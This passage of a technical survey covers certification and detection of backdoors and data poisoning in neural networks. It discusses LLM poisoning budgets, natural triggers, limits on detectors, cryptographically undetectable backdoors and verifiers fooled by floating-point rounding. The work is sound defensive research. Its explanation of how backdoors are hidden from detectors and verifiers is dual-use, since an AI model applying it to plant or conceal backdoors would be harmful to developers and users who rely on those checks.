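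To guarantee that no trigger changes the label of a clean input, the program has to check the joint formula given earlier, in which both the training data and the input vary. In the one-weight example, the true range of θ after two steps is 0.375 to 0.75, and the model answers A if θx is above 0.3. If a trigger can lower the input from 1 to 0.9, θx is at least 0.3375, so the program can certify the prediction against both changes. If a trigger can lower the input to 0.75, θx can fall to about 0.28, and the program can't certify the prediction.

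| Method | Predictions come from | Type of guarantee | Covers a trigger at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote | one decision tree | deterministic | no |
| Abstract Gradient Training | one network | deterministic | yes, for small changes to the input |
| FullCert | one network | deterministic | yes, for small changes to the input |
| MIBP-Cert | one network | deterministic | no |
| Exact encoding of the whole run | one model, so far linear | deterministic | possible, but not tested |
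| Partition voting | many models | deterministic | no |
| Smoothing over labels | linear models | deterministic | no |
| BagFlip | 1,000 models | high probability | yes, for a few changed features |

"Small changes" excludes triggers such as the white square in a black corner, which changes pixels by far more than a small ε allows. BagFlip comes closer to covering this kind of trigger because it limits how many features change but lets each one change by any amount.

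Changes to the input can also cause most of the loss in certified accuracy. In the retinal scan experiment, Sosnin and colleagues allowed the same ε during training and at test time. With ε = 0.009, the certified accuracy on altered inputs fell below 50% even when none of the training data was poisoned. A joint certificate therefore cannot be stronger than the network's ordinary local robustness.

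### Poisoning budgets in language models

Whether a certified budget is large enough depends on how many poisoned samples an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues measured this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared.

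The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they were about 0.00016% of the training text. The study also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data when an attacker poisoned fine-tuning data. It did not establish whether the pattern holds for larger models or for backdoors that produce more complex behaviour than gibberish.

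For language models, a poisoning budget stated as a percentage can be misleading. A guarantee against 0.0001% poisoned text would sound negligible, but it would cover more than half of the poisoned text used in the successful attack on the 13-billion-parameter model. Developers need a guarantee against a fixed number of documents, which partition voting provides.

Voting would be hard to apply to large language models, however. To withstand 250 inserted documents, a vote needs a gap of at least 500, and therefore at least 500 models that all agree. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text), so splitting its data among 500 models would give each one 520 million. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size. A language model also chooses a long sequence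 of tokens instead of one label, and the vote on each token would have to be certified.

Interval methods are hard to apply to language models for a different reason. Their ranges widen with every training step, and a language model trains for many thousands of steps. None of the certification papers discussed here applies its method to a language model. A known attack on such models uses 250 documents, but no certificate yet covers even a single poisoned document. The study's attack failed with 100 documents, but this doesn't guarantee safety, since a better-designed attack might succeed with that few.

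## What these checks can miss

If a verifier finds a patch that sends many images to one label, this shows that a trigger exists but not where it came from. The trigger could come from poisoned training data or hand-edited weights, or it could occur in a clean network without anyone planting it, as earlier sections showed.

Finding a trigger's origin usually takes evidence from outside the weights, such as the training data or a record of the training run. A developer who has the data can remove suspicious examples, retrain the network and check whether the trigger still works. If it doesn't, the trigger came from those examples, but they may not have been planted deliberately.

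### Triggers that look like ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed the trained model towards the answer "cat". The poisoned examples were still correctly labeled, so a person checking the data would have little reason to remove them.

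Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a small tennis ball to another photograph can make a network trained on the original ImageNet data classify the photograph as "tennis ball". Similarly, antlers make networks trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to predict "deer".

Suppose an attacker slips fifty photographs of cats in hats into one developer's dataset, while another developer collects exactly the same images because people like to photograph cats in hats. The training procedure produces the same network from both datasets, so no test of the data or the weights can tell which developer was attacked. Only an assumption about what natural images look like could separate the two cases, and nobody has a good formal description of that. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on some assumption:

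| Defence | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for outliers in the network's internal values | Poisoned examples stand out there | An attacker can design examples that blend in |
| Searching for a trigger of a certain size or shape | The real trigger has that form | A hat does not |
| Removing examples that don't help accuracy on clean data | Poisoned examples don't help it | Correctly labeled poison can |
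| Partition voting | Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

The trigger checks in the earlier sections belong in the second row, because the user chooses the trigger's shape. Partition voting doesn't require detecting poison. But if a few poisoned images can't change the vote, neither can a few photographs of a rare dog breed, which helps explain why the method loses accuracy.

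Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They write g(k) for the model's average output on examples with a feature when the training data contain k other examples of it. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more example. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to remove the planted one first. Their algorithm removes the examples that carry the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. It looks for the feature that gives an attacker the most control, which need not be one that an attacker added.

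A later theorem supports the view that detectors need assumptions. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider a detector that must work against any unknown backdoor. The detector has access even to the training data and the exact distribution of clean examples. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than a coin toss for some combination of clean distribution and backdoor.

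If the number of possible inputs is finite, the detector needs a training set that grows roughly with the square root of that number. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. By the theorem's formula, a detector that is allowed to be wrong 10% of the time would need more than 10⁹⁰⁰ training images, even if the clean and backdoored distributions overlap by at most 1%. The theorem doesn't rule out detectors that work against particular kinds of backdoor, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that these exist.

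### False alarms on clean models

The largest test of backdoor detectors so far is TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The organisers trained a mix of clean and poisoned models and ran detectors submitted by teams on them. According to the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), at least half the teams misjudged 4% to 14% of the clean models in most of the first twelve rounds.

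These models tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In some rounds, many of them also shared a training dataset. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and the teams judged many similar models correctly.

*EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of 552 clean models from the second round had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. But only 2 of the 72 clean models in that round's test set were misclassified by at least half the teams. The first figure covers models that have a natural trigger, while the second covers models that the teams' best detectors got wrong. Those detectors presumably didn't treat every trigger they found as a sign of poisoning.

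Reese and colleagues then tested whether natural triggers are as strong as planted ones. They took the traffic-sign models from round 11 and optimised patches to cause a consistent misclassification. With small patches, covering 5% to 15% of the sign, success rates above 80% occurred only on poisoned models. In many of these cases, the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. When it started from a class that the planted trigger was meant to change, 73% of the patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger. With such patches excluded, clean and poisoned models gave similar results, and no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

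This is the best practical reply to Khaddaj and colleagues, because it suggests that strength often separates planted triggers from natural ones. But the organisers had designed their triggers to be reliable, and an attacker who accepted a success rate of 60% could plant one that was no stronger than natural triggers. Strength is also less useful for distinguishing large triggers, since patches 48 pixels wide in the corner of a 256-pixel image had high success rates on both clean and poisoned models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* also reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor, including in a downloaded language model.

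An alarm on a clean model is false if it is meant to show that someone poisoned the model. But if a trigger check returns a patch that works, the weakness is real, because an attacker could use the patch whether or not anyone planted it. A user deciding whether to deploy the model should therefore look at the patch's size and success rate, though these are weak evidence for holding the supplier responsible.

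*EX-RAY* defends the distinction on grounds of fairness and usability. Any model that separates two similar kinds of bird may have a natural trigger between them, and its makers should not be blamed for that. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defences were evaluated only on backdoored models, so nobody knows how often they would flag a clean one.

### Undetectable backdoors

Even without natural triggers, a detector can fail if the attacker uses cryptography to hide the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell this classifier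 from an honestly trained one.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest and, if so, controls the output. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the altered and original networks differ.

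That remains true for a program that has all the weights, so an efficient verifier cannot return a counterexample that depends on the backdoor and can at best return "unknown". However, someone who inspects the weights may notice the signature component, because this construction does not hide it. The change that activates the backdoor also differs from input to input, so checks for one shared trigger do not cover it.

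The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit's output, and therefore the label. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that post-quantum cryptographers assume are hard.

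The trainer here uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so inspecting the data would not reveal the tampering. A training certificate would not help either, because it takes the starting weights as given.

Suppose an honest training method always produced robust networks, and a trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that every input to the backdoored network would have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could tell that network from a robust one. A sound verifier can never prove the backdoored network robust. If it could quickly prove the honest networks robust, its answers would reveal the backdoor. An efficient and sound verifier would therefore have to answer "unknown" for nearly all the honest networks as well. Undetectable backdoors thus make proofs hard to get, but any proof a sound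 verifier produces is still correct.

The second construction is a weak example of this. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out that anyone can efficiently find better adversarial examples for these networks than the secret key provides. The key therefore gives its holder no real advantage over an ordinary attacker.

Briefly retraining the delivered network may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent. Randomized smoothing works better because the smoothed classifier is robust up to a chosen distance, whatever the original network contains. But a trainer who knows that distance can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes to the input. Users could also supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the trainer used them.

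### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) describes a backdoor that stays hidden even from a detector with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the inputs into a much smaller number of values. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences by too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

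Suppose a toy first layer with two inputs computes 1.414·x₁ − x₂. Adding 12 to x₁ and 17 to x₂ changes the result by only 0.032, so the later layers receive almost the same value as before. Anyone can find this pair by trial and error, but with thousands of inputs, finding such a change is as hard as the lattice problems used in cryptography. The dishonest trainer generates the random matrix so that they know one such change, z. For any input x, the outputs for x and x + z are then almost equal.

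The probability that any test flags a backdoored network differs from the probability that it flags an honest one by at most about √(m/n), leaving out logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, this is 0.1, so the guarantee is not perfect. It needs no cryptographic assumption. The assumption matters only for the trainer's advantage, which is the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference that z causes. This ratio is at least about

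2^(n/m) / (√(nm)·β),

where β measures how much the later layers distort differences. In the same example, it is about 10²⁷ divided by β.

This effect does not violate local robustness. A violation consists of two nearby inputs with different labels, while here two distant inputs have nearly the same output. The input x + z lies outside the small box around x, and the network may be locally robust at both points. A trigger check doesn't apply either, because z leaves the output almost unchanged instead of moving it to a target label. To express the failure, a user would need a relational property such as

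for every x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≥ r, ‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ > δ,

where M(x) is the network's output, r is a minimum distance between inputs and δ is the smallest acceptable difference between outputs.

Such failures matter in systems that compare outputs, for example to decide whether two photographs show the same object. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues used the backdoor to alter an image of an ankle boot. The network's output for the original image was much closer to its output for the altered image than to its output for another, randomly chosen boot.

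The secret can also serve as proof of origin. Nobody else can feasibly find z, so a trainer who reveals it gives strong evidence of having trained the network. The user gets this evidence only if the trainer chooses to reveal z.

### What an exhaustive search would settle

Despite these results, a complete verifier can still decide any property it can express, given enough time. The results are independent of Wurm's theorem that the trigger question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. As Wurm explains, his theorem concerns the hardest networks and needs no cryptographic assumption, while Goldwasser and colleagues prove that one way of planting backdoors defeats every efficient detector.

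The table compares what a user with unlimited computing power could learn.

| Construction | What the trainer alters | What the detector may see | With unlimited computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | the network, by adding a signature check | only the network's answers | a search finds inputs that switch the output |
| Random hidden layer | the random numbers | everything except the key | a test can recognise the altered numbers if the layer is wide enough |
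| Compressing first layer | the random numbers | everything except z | a search finds z, but honest networks contain such changes too |

The last row follows from the guarantee. If honest networks rarely contained a change like z, an exhaustive search would tell the two kinds of network apart, which contradicts the bound on every possible test. So even a search that settled whether such a change exists would not show where it came from. In practice, a user would not finish the search, because a 256-bit key alone has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

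None of these constructions uses poisoned data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) explains why for attackers who act only through the labels of training examples. If training on such examples teaches a network which inputs are triggers, the training procedure is a method for learning that rule, so a defender with as many labeled examples can run it and recover the rule. Poisoned labels therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn.

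Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when learning the rule amounted to solving a hard lattice problem.

A backdoor with an unlearnable rule therefore cannot have come from poisoned labels alone. A backdoor with a simple, learnable rule may have come from poisoned labels, but a supplier could also have written the rule directly into the weights. Defenders can rarely use Kaneko's result before an attack, because they rarely have the representative examples of triggered inputs that it requires. The result is about recovering a backdoor's rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and it does not cover training inputs that an attacker has optimised around a secret key.

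### The network that actually runs

A verifier's proof can also be correct for the function it analyses but fail to hold for the deployed network, because most verifiers assume exact real numbers, while the deployed program rounds after each operation. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order of addition can change from one run to the next.

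Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic. But the deployed network's output may lie outside those bounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit-recognition networks to exploit this gap. The networks' behaviour depended on number precision or the order of operations, so the trigger was in the computing environment rather than the image. In one case, accuracy was 98.11% in one environment and 0.11% in another. For some networks, changing only the number of images processed at once switched the bad behaviour on or off.

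Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method behind α,β-CROWN. None gave guarantees that held for every deployment. All eight failed on the networks whose behavior depended on numerical precision. Of the three networks whose behavior depended on the order of operations, all eight verifiers handled the easiest and failed on the hardest. DeepPoly, DeepZ and their refined versions also handled the middle one, which the researchers attribute to luck. The hardest network never misbehaved in the environments they tried, but some possible orders of operations would make it misbehave.

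The direct remedy is to verify the arithmetic that the deployed program uses. Interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the order of operations is fixed and known and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. The certificate then applies only to that setup, so a new processor, software library or batch size may require a new proof. Fixed-point arithmetic, which some small devices use, is another option because its rounding error has a known limit.

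If the order of additions can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always give the extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is. They expect sound verifiers for deployed networks to need strong assumptions about the environment, because verification would otherwise take too much computation. Modelling the arithmetic bit by bit can also raise the worst-case difficulty. According to Wurm, verification of networks in finite-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-complete if the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

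For ordinary networks, it may be enough to use a cruder method, in which the verifier adds an allowance for rounding error at every layer. A textbook bound limits the rounding error of a sum of n terms, added in any order, to about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.006, so a proven margin of 0.02 at that point would be large enough to cover it. The allowances accumulate in a deep network, so the verifier returns "unknown" more often. For a network built to exploit rounding, they would be too large for the verifier to prove anything.

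Rounding also affects training certificates. Partition voting, for example, relies on repeatable training. If a graphics processor adds numbers in an order that varies between runs, rounding can produce different weights from identical data. The developer therefore has to use deterministic settings, which may slow training.
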